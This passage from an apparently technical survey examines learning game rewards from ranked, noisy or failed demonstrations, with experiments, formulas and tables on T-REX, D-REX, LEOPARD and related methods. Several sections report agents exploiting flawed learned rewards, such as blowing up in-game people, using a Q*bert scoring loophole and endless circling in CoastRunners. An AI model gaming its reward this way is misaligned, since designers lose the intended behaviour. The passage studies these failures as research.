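The researchers also used 47 recordings of an expert steering a real telepresence robot politely around people. For safety, they recorded the 59 failures in a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Adding the failures again improved the intended behaviour. But both methods avoided the bad behaviour about equally well, which suggests that imitating polite driving was already enough to avoid rude driving. The test is also somewhat circular, because nobody knew the true reward for politeness and the researchers used one they had learned from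 the recordings with the ordinary method.

IRLF had an easier task than T-REX because its designers supplied the features, including the robot's position relative to the obstacle, whereas T-REX has to discover features such as eggs in an image. IRLF needs successful demonstrations too. Xie, Li and Zhang, in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also used both successes and failures. They used the failures to set linear inequalities that narrow the range of possible rewards.

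*On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) relies much more heavily on failures. It trained a discriminator to measure how much an agent's behaviour differs from failed attempts, and used the difference as a reward in tasks where the ordinary reward is rare. The method performed about as well as existing ones. But being unlike past failures is a weak goal by itself, because an agent can also fail in a new way.

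### LEOPARD: bad play below the agent's own

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that learns from failures, rankings and other feedback at once. (This is a different Brown from the one who developed T-REX.) A teacher can supply positive demonstrations, negative demonstrations, a ranking within each group, and comparisons between clips of the agent's play.

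LEOPARD turns all of this into partial orderings, which are rankings that may leave some pairs undecided. Every positive demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done, and every negative demonstration ranks below it:

negative demonstration < agent's play < positive demonstration

The method treats each recording as the winner of a contest against all the recordings below it. If R(i) is the predicted return of recording i, the probability that it wins is

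P(i) = exp(βR(i)) / [exp(βR(i)) + Σ exp(βR(k))]

where the sum runs over every recording k that ranks below i, and β expresses how reliable the feedback is. With only two recordings and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is

L = − Σ ln P(i) + smoothness term

The smoothness term is the average squared change in reward from one step to the next. It discourages sudden jumps, which make a reward harder for an agent to learn from.

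Suppose the predicted returns are 2 for a positive demonstration, 1 for the agent's play and 0 for a negative demonstration, with β equal to 1. The positive demonstration beats the other two with probability 0.67, and the agent's play beats the negative demonstration with probability 0.73. Without the smoothness term, the loss is 0.41 + 0.31 = 0.72. The researchers proved that if the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the predicted returns must rank every pair in the orderings correctly. This example shows that the ranking can also be correct when the loss is slightly higher.

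Like Christiano and colleagues, the researchers alternated between training the agent and refitting the reward network, each time adding the agent's new play to the data. As training goes on, each negative demonstration is therefore compared with a wider range of play, so some of that play should be more likely to resemble the demonstration except for the mistake, much as recording B resembles C.

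The orderings aren't always true, however. In Cliff Walking, the agent has to cross a grid along the edge of a cliff. An untrained agent falls off so often that its play can easily be as bad as the negative demonstrations, so ranking it above them would be wrong. For this game, the researchers ranked the positive demonstrations above both the agent's play and the negative demonstrations, but didn't rank those two against each other.

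LEOPARD also ranks positive demonstrations above the agent's own play, which would cause problems with mediocre demonstrators. If the agent improves on a positive demonstration, the reward network still learns to give the agent's better play a lower reward. T-REX has no such rule. For someone with only poor recordings, LEOPARD's treatment of negative demonstrations is more useful than its treatment of positive ones.

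### When bad examples displaced good ones

The researchers tested LEOPARD in Cliff Walking, Lunar Lander and two simulated robots. They changed some of these tasks so that every game had a fixed length, which keeps the arbitrary constant from affecting the agent. A program supplied all the feedback. It made the positive demonstrations by training agents on the true reward, and the negative ones by training agents to get as little of that reward as possible. The table gives the average final score over 16 runs, with some failed runs in Cliff Walking left out:

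| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Positive demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and positive | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Positive and negative | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Negative demonstrations were part of the best combination only in Cliff Walking. According to the paper's text, the full mixture did best there, but the paper's final results show a score of 883 for positive and negative demonstrations without comparisons and 514 for the full mixture. The runner-up scored 670. The standard errors are 79 for the winner and 116 for the runner-up, so the gap between them could be chance. In Half Cheetah and Ant, scores dropped by much more than the noise when negative demonstrations replaced comparisons.

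The negative demonstrations may not have done harm themselves, because the researchers kept the total amount of feedback roughly constant, so an agent that received negative demonstrations received fewer positive ones. When they combined comparisons with positive demonstrations, for example, they used half the maximum amount of each. In Ant, replacing half of the positive demonstrations with comparisons lowered the score only from 3,000 to 2,630, while replacing them with negative demonstrations lowered it to 754. So negative demonstrations were a poor substitute for other feedback. To find out whether they help when added to positive demonstrations instead of replacing them, the researchers would have had to compare half the positive demonstrations alone with the same half plus the negative ones.

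The choice of negative demonstrations probably explains much of this. The worst possible Half Cheetah presumably runs backwards as fast as it can, and learning that this is bad teaches the network little about how to run forwards well. Brown, Ek and Mullins noted that demonstrations are usually so different from the agent's play that the network can easily separate the two. Once it does, the loss on those pairs is low and they barely affect training.

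In Cliff Walking, by contrast, most of the lost reward comes from a single mistake, falling off the cliff, which the agent is bound to encounter. The agent loses 100 points for a fall and 1 for each ordinary step, and earns 5 for each step spent at the goal. The researchers excluded runs in which the reward fell below −3,000 after the first round of training, which takes nearly 30 falls in a 250-step game. They removed three of the 16 runs with only positive demonstrations and none of those with both positive and negative demonstrations. This fits the idea that the negative demonstrations taught the agent to avoid the edge, but three against none is weak evidence, and the full mixture still had two runs below the cutoff.

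The agents trained only on comparisons also learned to avoid the cliff, without any negative demonstrations. They scored −252, almost exactly what an agent gets if it spends all 250 steps without falling or reaching the goal, so avoiding the worst outcome was easier in that game than reaching the goal.

### Removing a mistake without teaching the goal

Negative examples can also come from an agent that has already gone wrong. The blog post *value generalisation value correction* describes a small video game called Humans, in which the player drills through obstacles so people can walk to safety. Each rescue extends a yellow score bar. The player can also blow people up, which makes a large yellow frowning face appear over the bar.

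A network learned from labelled recordings to recognise rescues. It was nearly perfect on held-out examples, but it had mostly learned to detect the growing yellow bar. The frowning face produced an even stronger response, so an agent trained on this reward blew up everyone it could. The program then added the screens that had earned this agent high reward to the training data as low-scoring examples and retrained the network. With the corrected reward, the best policy was to drill constantly, which saves nearly everyone.

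A reader who repeated the experiment found that the correction had less effect than it seemed to. On artificial screens where the bar grew without a rescue, the network's response was 0.578 before the correction and 0.597 after it, so the network still rewarded the bar. When a person reached safety but the bar stayed frozen, the response remained near 0. This held with up to 720 negative examples.

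Positive examples worked better. The reader edited some rescue screens so that the bar didn't move, and labelled them as rescues. With as few as 40 of these, the network started to respond to rescues in which the bar was frozen. Its response to the bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191, although no examples of the bar alone were labelled negative.

The reason is the same as with the fruit and eggs. In ordinary play, a rescue and a growing bar always occur together, so no recording of bad play can show which of the two matters. The negative examples ruled out the frowning face but left that question open. This experiment used a network that classifies screens, not one trained on rankings, and T-REX would have avoided this particular error because it blanks out the score. But rankings also can't separate two things that always occur together in a game.

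### Which bad recordings are worth adding?

Negative demonstrations matter most in situations that good players never reach. An agent that imitates polite driving stays close to what the polite driver did, which may be why the failures added so little protection in the telepresence experiment. An agent trained on a learned reward explores by trial and error, so it will eventually reach the obstacle that every good player avoided. If the reward is flat there, it gives the agent no incentive to avoid the obstacle.

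Thoroughly bad play is still useful, as the ranked random movement in the grid worlds showed. But in a game where bad players do everything badly at once, a competent demonstration with a single flaw is a better negative example. For instance, to stop a game character from staying close to the walls, a developer could record good play that stays close to the walls and rank it below equally good play that doesn't.

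Recording both versions on the same level would help, because the background, layout and available fruit would be the same in both and the network couldn't use them to predict the ranking. In the Fruitbot project, each recording came from a different level. Nobody seems to have tested T-REX with pairs matched by level, but they would be easy to make in a game that can generate the same level twice.

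T-REX picks snippets at random, so most of those it takes from the flawed recording in such a pair would miss the mistakes. If that recording is 1,000 frames long and contains two well-separated eggs, only about 100 of its 951 possible 50-frame snippets include an egg. The other 90 percent show play as good as in the better recording but are still labeled worse. Cutting the snippets around the mistakes would avoid this, but someone would have to mark them first.

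## Where do the rankings come from, and how many errors can they contain?

In most T-REX experiments, the ranking came from the game's own score. This ranking has no errors if the score measures what the designer wants, but a designer who has such a score has little need to learn a reward. Without one, the ranking has to come from human judges, the order in which a learner made its attempts, how much the play was deliberately degraded, or another model. All of these sources misorder some pairs, and the effect on the learned reward depends on which pairs are wrong as well as how many.

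### When crowd workers did the ranking

Brown and colleagues showed their Atari recordings to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers read a brief description of the game's goal, watched two recordings side by side, and picked the better one or answered "Not Sure". The researchers collected six answers per pair and used the most common one as the label. They dropped pairs where the vote tied or "Not Sure" won, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

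| Game | Correct labels | Best recording | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |

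With the workers' labels, the agents beat the best recording in five of the eight games, compared with seven for the true ranking. Every T-REX score is the best of three runs, so small differences mean little. (The paper's main text gives the accuracy as 63 to 88 percent, which leaves out Enduro.)

Label accuracy alone doesn't explain these results. In Enduro, the workers ordered 34 of 58 pairs correctly, and the agent scored almost nothing. In Beam Rider, they ordered 34 of 54 correctly, and the agent did as well as with the true ranking. In Pong, almost 80 percent of the labels were right, yet the score fell from −2 to −13.

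T-REX's rule for choosing snippets may account for some of this, because it can lead the network to favour later stages of a game even if the labels are random. That helps in Breakout but hardly in Pong, where one rally looks much like another once the score is hidden. In Enduro, where the researchers didn't use the rule, the network could learn only from the workers' labels. Training T-REX on random labels would show how much of its tolerance for errors comes from the rule, but nobody seems to have tried this.

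Collecting six answers per pair helped less than one might expect. If each worker had been right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would have been right about 91 percent of the time, but no game reached that. The typical result was about 79 percent, which independent workers would produce if each were right a little over 60 percent of the time. Or the workers may have been more accurate than this but tended to make the same mistakes, which voting can't remove. Brown and colleagues regarded the labels as a worst case, because the workers hadn't made the recordings and some probably clicked at random. Labelling 66 pairs six times each took 396 judgements, so the human effort was greater than the number of pairs suggests.

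In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, people comparing short clips were wrong 5 to 10 percent of the time. Simulated mistakes at those rates did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of labels generated from the score, or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer generated labels. They suspected that human labels did worse because of mistakes, differences in judgment between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels on small parts of the game.

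### Why the kind of error matters

Brown and colleagues also deliberately added errors, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They started with nine recordings ranked correctly, then repeatedly swapped neighbours at random. The agent kept performing well until about 15 percent of the 36 pairs, or roughly five, were in the wrong order.

This kind of error is mild, because swapping two neighbours in the correct order gets only that pair wrong, and neighbours are usually similar in quality. To put the worst of nine recordings above the best, at least eight of the 36 pairs, or 22 percent, have to be wrong. So within the range that T-REX tolerated, no ranking in the test put the worst recording above the best. Crowd workers can make that mistake in a single answer. Their labels can also contradict each other, with A above B, B above C and C above A, which can't happen in a shuffled ranking.

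The effect of wrong labels depends on which pairs they fall on. Suppose half the pairs of Enduro snippets differ by one overtake and the other half by ten, and a quarter of all labels are wrong. If the judge guesses on the close pairs and is always right about the others, the loss is lowest when each overtake has a reward of about 0.45. The network then assigns a probability of 99 percent to the correct order when the difference is ten overtakes. If the errors are instead spread evenly over all pairs, the best reward is only about 0.12, and the probability for a ten-overtake difference falls to 77 percent. Both rewards favour overtaking, but an accidental pattern in the recordings can more easily outweigh the smaller one.

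Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, found a similar contrast with a method that trains an agent directly on comparisons, without a reward network. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, errors independent of the quality gap ruined learning, while errors concentrated near ties barely affected it. If a judge gets every comparison wrong with probability q, the average learning signal shrinks to

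1 − 2q

of its full size, or half when q is 0.25. If q is high only for close pairs, the clear comparisons keep nearly all their weight. A habit of favouring whichever recording comes first also does little harm, because it cancels out on average when the order of presentation is random.

Systematic errors are harder to deal with. A judge who mistakes speed for skill will rank fast, reckless drivers too high every time, and the network will learn to reward speed. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated judges whose mistakes depended on what the recordings contained. They used simulated robots and made 10 to 40 percent of the labels wrong. Some of these error patterns badly hurt RIME, a method for detecting and discarding wrong labels, and methods without such a filter did better in most settings. RIME was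 built for random errors, which tend to conflict with the other labels, while consistent mistakes are harder to tell from a real preference.

One of their simulated judges reversed every pair that the reward network was least able to separate. Yu's finding that near-tie errors are harmless does not apply here, because it requires the judge to be right more often than wrong. Consistent reversals train the network to rank these close pairs backwards, whereas guesses would cancel out.

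A single tolerable error rate is therefore hard to give. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier findings that 10 percent wrong labels can significantly harm an agent's performance, and that human labellers disagree roughly 25 percent of the time. The Hopper figure of 15 percent applies to neighbour swaps on one robot, while the Beam Rider agent tolerated 37 percent.

### Ranking a learner's attempts by date

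Attempts can be ranked by the order in which a learner made them, so nobody has to rank them by hand. Brown and colleagues tested this on the simulated robots by ranking each set of recordings from earliest to latest, assuming that later attempts were better. Agents trained on these rankings beat the best recording in seven of eight sets, the same number as agents trained on the true rankings, and travelled further than those agents in four sets.

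The exception was the larger set of recordings for Ant, where the agent travelled only 1.3 units. T-REX had also failed on that set with the true ranking, so the time order was probably not the main cause.

These recordings suited the method because they came from PPO, which trained on the true reward and usually improved over time. The researchers had also used true performance to choose the recordings in each set. They didn't test time order on Atari, where it would sometimes have given the network little useful information. In Enduro, for example, the learner scored nothing for its first 3,000 updates, so ranking those attempts by time would mostly reflect meaningless changes in its driving.

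People improve less steadily than PPO. They get tired and may play worse for a while after switching to a better strategy. A player who keeps reaching harder levels may also look less and less competent. Even steady improvement is useful only if the learner is pursuing the intended goal. For example, ranking the CoastRunners agent's attempts by date would put its endless circling at the top.

### D-REX: making play worse on purpose

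D-REX produces a ranking without judges or a record of someone's progress. Brown and colleagues start with a few unranked recordings and damage the play by known amounts:

1. Train a behavioural clone on the recordings. The Atari experiments used ten per game.
2. Let the clone play while replacing some of its actions with random ones. In Atari, the chance of a random action was 2, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, with 20 games at each level.
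3. Rank the new games by how much randomness they contain, with the least random at the top. Games at the same level count as equal.
4. Fit a reward network to this ranking with the T-REX loss.
5. Train a new agent on the learned reward.

The 100 games give 4,000 ranked pairs of recordings without any human judgement. But unlike T-REX, D-REX can't learn its reward without a working copy of the game and the players' actions, which it uses to train the clone.

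The method assumes that the clone plays better than chance and that more randomness makes it worse. Brown and colleagues support this with a simplified calculation. Suppose each situation has one best action out of n, the clone picks it with probability β, and a random action replaces the clone's choice with probability ε. Then

share of wrong actions = (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(1 − 1/n)

With 18 possible actions, a clone that chooses correctly 60 percent of the time is wrong 40 percent of the time without noise, 67 percent when half its actions are random, and 94 percent when all of them are. Its error rate rises with noise whenever the clone is more accurate than a random guess, which is right 1/n of the time with n possible actions. The calculation treats situations as independent, so it ignores how one mistake can lead to another. In the actual games, average scores fell almost steadily as noise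 increased.

| Game | Best recording | Clone without added noise | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best recording in six of seven games, again using the best of three runs. Excluding Q\*bert, where the agent exploited the known scoring loophole, the average improvement over the best recording was 39 percent.

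Random play usually ends a game early, so a reward for staying alive might explain the ranking. To check this, the researchers trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every step. D-REX did better than this agent in every game except Pong. This is evidence against the idea that such methods mostly teach an agent to survive, which the Fruitbot team suspected of T-REX. The idea may be right for Pong, because a random player loses quickly and a reward for long rallies would therefore fit much of the ranking, as it did with T-REX.

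### Does play get worse evenly?

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores the distances between them. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* objects that this builds a false assumption into the reward. Take three recordings with increasing noise. For any given gap between the best and the worst, the loss is lowest when the middle one's return lies exactly halfway:

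R(middle) = [R(best) + R(worst)] / 2

The same holds whether the noise levels are 0, 50 and 100 percent or 0, 1 and 100 percent. But play with 1 percent random actions should be almost as good as play with none.

The researchers added noise to trained agents in five Atari games and five simulated-robot tasks and measured how performance fell. An S-shaped curve fitted the results very closely, with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for D-REX's assumption. (An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.) The curve is

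performance(η) = c / [1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))] + y₀

where η is the noise level, c sets the height of the drop, x₀ its position, k its steepness and direction, and y₀ the vertical offset. With c = 100, k = −20, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = 0, performance is about 100 without noise, 73 at 25 percent noise, 2 at 50 percent and 0 at 75 percent. Most of the loss happens in one step, and the last two levels are almost equally bad.

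Their remedy, Self-Supervised Reward Regression or SSRR, has three phases. First, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning produces a rough reward and a policy from the poor demonstrations, and the program records the policy's play at many noise levels. It then scores these recordings with the rough reward and fits the S-shaped curve to the scores, which smooths out much of their error. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that each recording's return matches the curve at its noise level:

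L = average of [R(recording) − performance(η)]²

On three simulated robots, agents trained this way scored 2.6 to 3.4 times the average demonstration's score, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. A real robot arm also learned a table-tennis stroke that returned the ball 32 percent faster than the demonstrated strokes did.

The objection is weaker than the halfway result suggests, because a network can't set each recording's return freely. It has to compute the return from the frames, and games with 0 and 1 percent noise contain nearly the same frames. Besides the curve, SSRR used a better way of generating the noisy recordings, which exposed the rough reward to noisy play during training. When both methods learned from noisy clones instead, the correlation between learned and true reward was similar: 0.88 for SSRR and 0.85 for D-REX on HalfCheetah, 0.65 and 0.62 on Ant, and about zero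 for both on Hopper. SSRR reached 0.94 or more on all three only with the better recordings. D-REX reached only 0.20 on Ant with those same recordings, so the curve mattered a great deal there.

The remedy is untested in video games, because the researchers measured noise curves in Atari but trained agents only on robots. The first phase would be a problem, since plain adversarial inverse reinforcement learning never beat random play when Tucker and colleagues tried it on Atari.

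Random actions also produce a narrow range of bad play. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, noted that the damage depends on whether the noise occurs at important moments. A random turn does little harm on an empty road but can cause a crash in traffic. Noise is also unlikely to produce a player who consistently follows a bad plan, such as staying behind the same lorry for the whole race. Their alternative method degraded play more systematically, and its learned rewards correlated with the true reward at least as well as those of an existing method.

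### Rankings built up from an expert

If good demonstrations are available, a program can rank the agent's own play below them. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) treats training as a game between two players. One chooses a reward that fits the rankings, and the other chooses a policy that maximises it. The rankings can place the agent's behaviour below the expert's, and they can also include automatically generated mixtures of the two and recordings that a person ranked beforehand.

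Their loss pulls every reward in the worse recording towards 0 and every reward in the better one towards a chosen number k:

L = average of (r − 0)² over the worse + average of (r − k)² over the better

Unlike the T-REX loss, this one fixes where zero is, but it also assumes that ranked recordings are evenly spaced in reward. In a full ranking of twelve, the sixth recording is the better one in five pairs and the worse one in six, so the loss pulls its rewards towards 5k/11. SSRR criticises D-REX for the same kind of assumption.

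The program creates mixtures by averaging the agent's and the expert's observations. A mixture that is three-quarters expert gets a target of 0.75k. The resulting order is correct if the true reward is linear in the observations, which is more plausible for a robot's joint positions than for game screens. Averaging two Enduro screens, for example, would produce an image with two faint sets of cars.

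The mixtures helped the agents reach nearly expert performance on five simulated robots with a single expert recording. They weren't enough for two harder tasks, opening a door and turning a pen in a robotic hand. Sikchi and colleagues solved those by adding rankings of ten recordings from another agent's training. On the door task, the method tolerated noise in at least 60 percent of the added preferences. T-REX might not tolerate as much, because this method also had expert recordings to show the agent what success looked like.

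Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026), build a sequence of policies that starts with bad play and improves step by step. They clone the rejected recordings to get the first policy, then use the preferred recordings to estimate Q, the return the expert could expect after each action. Each new policy shifts probability towards actions with a higher Q:

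new probability ∝ old probability × exp(Q / α)

Suppose two actions start equally likely, their Q values differ by 1, and α is 1. The better action's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95 in three steps. The researchers proved that every step improves the policy if the estimate of Q is exact and the preferred recordings come from an optimal player.

They use the sequence to test reward functions rather than to train agents. A good reward should put the policies in the same order, which they measure with a rank correlation. In DoorKey, a maze game where the agent must find a key and open a door, the true reward scored 0.98 on their sequence but only 0.83 on one made with D-REX-style noise. On HalfCheetah, the figures were 0.99 and 0.94. They attribute the lower scores to the noisiest policies, which all behave almost randomly and so have no reliable order. The new sequence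 needs an expert at the top, so it can't replace D-REX when every demonstration is poor.

### Language models as judges

A language model can compare play if the game describes events in text. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels that shows short text messages on 10 to 20 percent of its screens. They collected messages from agents at different stages of training and had Llama 2, Meta's language model, pick which of two messages was better for the player, or pick neither. They then trained a reward network on these answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, treating "neither" as a tie.

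Before training an agent, the researchers set all rewards below a threshold to zero and reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game. The threshold limits the effect of bad judgements, but it also means the agent cannot be penalised more for a harmful event than for a dull one.

An agent trained only on this reward earned a higher NetHack score than one trained on the score itself. This may be partly because Llama 2 ranked messages such as "The door opens." highly, so the agent was rewarded for progress before it earned points. Larger versions of Llama 2 also produced better agents in a task that required reaching the third dungeon level. Llama 2 is far weaker than current models, so its results probably understate how well language models can judge.

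For their main experiments, Klissarov and colleagues don't report how often the model's choices agree with people's, and a high score doesn't measure this. The wording of the instructions also affected the agent's behavior. In a task to find a character called the oracle, one version produced an agent that made itself hallucinate the oracle, while another with nearly the same meaning produced an agent that went down the dungeon to look for it. In both cases, they combined the learned reward with the game's own reward.

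More recent work uses models that can look at the screen. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) has vision-language models compare pairs of clips in place of human judges. It also describes a loss that copes better with wrong labels, which for a single pair is

L = 1 − P

where P is the probability the network gives to the labelled order. The push on each frame is then P(1 − P) instead of 1 − P. If the network disagrees with a label by a margin of 5, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.007, so a mistaken label has almost no effect. A correct label has just as little effect when the network is confidently wrong.

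In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) had vision-language models annotate game recordings with human-defined rewards rather than compare recordings. Yu's experiments suggest that comparisons are more reliable, since language-model judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when they compared two attempts than when they scored each one separately.

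Yu also trained agents entirely on a language model's comparisons, in a landing task with an extra requirement that the usual reward leaves out. The agents met the requirement in all five runs but landed far less often than agents trained on perfect comparisons. Early in training, most attempts were failures of similar quality, and the model ranked those little better than chance. Errors on near-ties do little harm when there are also clear comparisons to learn from, but this task provided few clear comparisons. A set of uniformly bad recordings would pose the same problem, so the set should include some that are clearly better than the rest.

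## Which design choices decide what the reward captures?

The same ranked recordings can lead T-REX to reward different things, depending on what the network takes as input, how the snippets are cut and how the output is scaled. Brown and colleagues gave reasons for most of their design choices but rarely published results without them. Much of the evidence about the effects of these choices therefore comes from other work on related methods.

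### What the network sees

Brown and colleagues hid the score and lives in every Atari game so that the reward network couldn't rely on the score alone, for example by counting its digits. They also hid other displays, which they chose game by game:

| Game | Also hidden |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Sector number, number of enemy ships left |
| Enduro | Bottom half of the dashboard, including the car's position in the race |
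| Hero | Power level, inventory |
| Seaquest | Number of divers found, oxygen meter |

An agent might play well with a reward taken directly from the score, but we could then draw no conclusions from the experiment about tasks without a score, which are the reason for learning a reward.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, showed how easily a network can take this shortcut. They trained networks to predict the exact reward in each frame of expert play, then blurred different parts of the screen to see which ones affected the predictions. The ball mattered most in Breakout, but the score display mattered most in Seaquest. Seaquest updates the display in the same frame that the player earns the points, while Breakout updates it one frame later, so the Seaquest network only had to detect that some pixels had changed. When the researchers removed the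 display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier.

The effect of hiding the score display on agents is less clear. Without the display, an agent trained on the learned Seaquest reward scored 540 instead of 712. But an agent trained on the true reward also did worse, scoring 934 instead of 1,746, so the noisier learned reward may not have caused the drop. These networks also learned from exact rewards, not rankings. Li and colleagues, who do use rankings, write that the network often focuses mainly on the score if it is visible, but they give no figures.

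Choosing masks by hand requires someone who knows the game well enough to tell a shortcut from part of the goal. In Enduro, the mask left the odometer visible, and the trained network responded to it. A high reading is a fair sign of good play, but a car also gains distance while others are overtaking it. In Seaquest, the masks hide the submarine's remaining air from the reward network, even though whether the submarine should surface depends on it. A designer whose game has no score would still have to decide whether to mask each timer, map and health bar.

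The network also takes only four consecutive screen images as input. Li and colleagues varied how many steps their transformer processes together. On Atari, each step is a stack of four images.

| Steps read together | HalfCheetah | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,923 | 734 |
| 5 | 4,956 | 1,079 |
| 10 | 2,884 | 1,282 |

More context seemed to help in Space Invaders, although the scores varied a lot. On HalfCheetah, ten steps of context did worse than one, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. The number of steps also sets the length of the snippets they rank, so the test can't separate the benefit of more context from the benefit of longer snippets.

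Because T-REX's network doesn't receive the player's actions, the reward can't penalise an action that has no visible effect on the screen. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues added a standard penalty for large joint forces by hand. They checked that this penalty alone doesn't make a robot run, but they don't report how well the learned reward works without it. Li and colleagues do give their Atari networks the actions, but they don't compare results with and without them.

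### Cutting and pairing the snippets

Longer snippets make the inherited labels more reliable. Suppose a good Enduro driver overtakes once every 100 frames on average and a bad one once every 200, at random moments. With 50-frame snippets, 53 percent of pairs have equal numbers of overtakes, and the snippet labelled better has more overtakes in 70 percent of the rest. With 200-frame snippets, 21 percent of pairs are tied, and the label is right in 77 percent of the rest.

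*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning several objectives from comparisons, includes one of the few recent tests of snippet length. Snippets were 1, 35 or 50 steps long, and with 300 comparisons from each teacher, longer ones worked better. Asking teachers to compare the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain also helped, but much less.

When people judge the snippets directly, longer snippets mean fewer comparisons. *SP3O* (2026), which trains an agent from comparisons without a reward network, points out that a judge who can watch N frames can compare only N/(2L) pairs of snippets of length L. With 10,000 frames, that means 5,000 pairs of single frames or 100 pairs of 50-frame snippets. Single frames are hard to judge because the judge has to guess what will happen next, while a small number of long snippets gives a noisy estimate. The best length balances the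 two errors.

This trade-off is different for T-REX, because its labels come from whole games and cutting longer snippets takes no extra human time. But with longer snippets, each label covers more frames, which makes it harder to tell which frames mattered. Long snippets from a dozen recordings also overlap more, so they offer less variety.

Brown and colleagues report only one length comparison, their switch from short snippets to whole games in Enduro. To get 2,000 different examples from 66 pairs of games, they cut up to five frames from the start of each game and varied how many of the remaining frames they kept. Whole games have the right labels, but they can differ in length. If better drivers' games last longer, a constant positive reward fits the ranking again.

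#### The start-time rule

In T-REX's training pairs, the better snippet never starts earlier than the worse one, so a network that could detect elapsed time would order every pair correctly unless both snippets started at the same moment. Many games contain cues to elapsed time. In Enduro, the lighting changes as the race goes on, and the screen that D-REX's network rewarded most shows one of these changes. Makiievskyi and colleagues suspected that the backgrounds gave a similar cue in Procgen.

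Testing the network on held-out pairs won't reveal the problem if the same rule produced both those pairs and the training pairs. Brown and colleagues set aside 20 percent of the Atari pairs in their D-REX experiments to decide when to stop training, but a measure of elapsed time would also have ordered those pairs correctly.

Starting both snippets at the same moment would also avoid comparing the end of a bad game with the start of a good one, but the network couldn't use elapsed time to tell which snippet was better. Better players would usually still be further along at that moment, so the network could learn to reward progress. Brown and colleagues don't report trying this, and they give no figures for their claim that the rule works better than choosing snippets at random.

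Sestini and colleagues start their snippets at random moments, and on most simulated robots their agents do about as well as agents trained on the true reward. So a rule for where snippets start isn't always necessary. But a running robot looks much the same early and late in an episode, so this result is weak evidence about games with distinct stages.

#### Which recordings to compare

D-REX's robot experiments used 20 evenly spaced noise levels and dropped pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which removed 85 of the 190 possible pairs of levels. The reward therefore mostly reflects large differences in quality. Li and colleagues used the same threshold on robots, but neither group seems to have published a comparison without it.

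The number of ranked recordings may matter less than expected. Sestini and colleagues ranked 100, 50, 10 or 5 percent of the recordings in each robot dataset and saw little overall decline. For Hopper, 5 percent was just ten recordings. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the score rose from 43 with all the recordings to 55 with 5 percent, which they couldn't explain. Their offline agents also imitate the recordings directly, so they depend less on the reward than a T-REX agent does. On some datasets, even a constant reward produced good scores.

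### Scaling the output

In the robot experiments, Brown and colleagues trained five reward networks on different random pairs and averaged their outputs to reduce overfitting, since the other four networks may not learn an accidental pattern that one picks up. They first divided each network's output by its standard deviation so that a network with outputs between 0 and 10 wouldn't dominate the average over one with outputs between 0 and 1. They don't report how a single network would have performed.

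D-REX averaged three networks and normalised the rewards using a running mean. Unlike dividing by the standard deviation, subtracting a mean shifts the zero point, so a frame with below-average reward counts against the agent even if it is harmless. In a game that the agent can end early, this could change which behaviour is best.

In theory, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it can still affect training. On one HalfCheetah dataset, Sestini and colleagues rescaled the true reward to resemble their learned one, and the agent did better. They think the rescaled reward made future returns easier to estimate. So an agent trained on a learned reward can beat one trained on the true reward even if the learned reward doesn't describe the goal any better.

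For Atari, Brown and colleagues used one network in T-REX and passed its output through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, to reduce scaling problems. This also makes the reward positive on every frame, so the agent always gains reward by staying alive.

### When staying alive always pays

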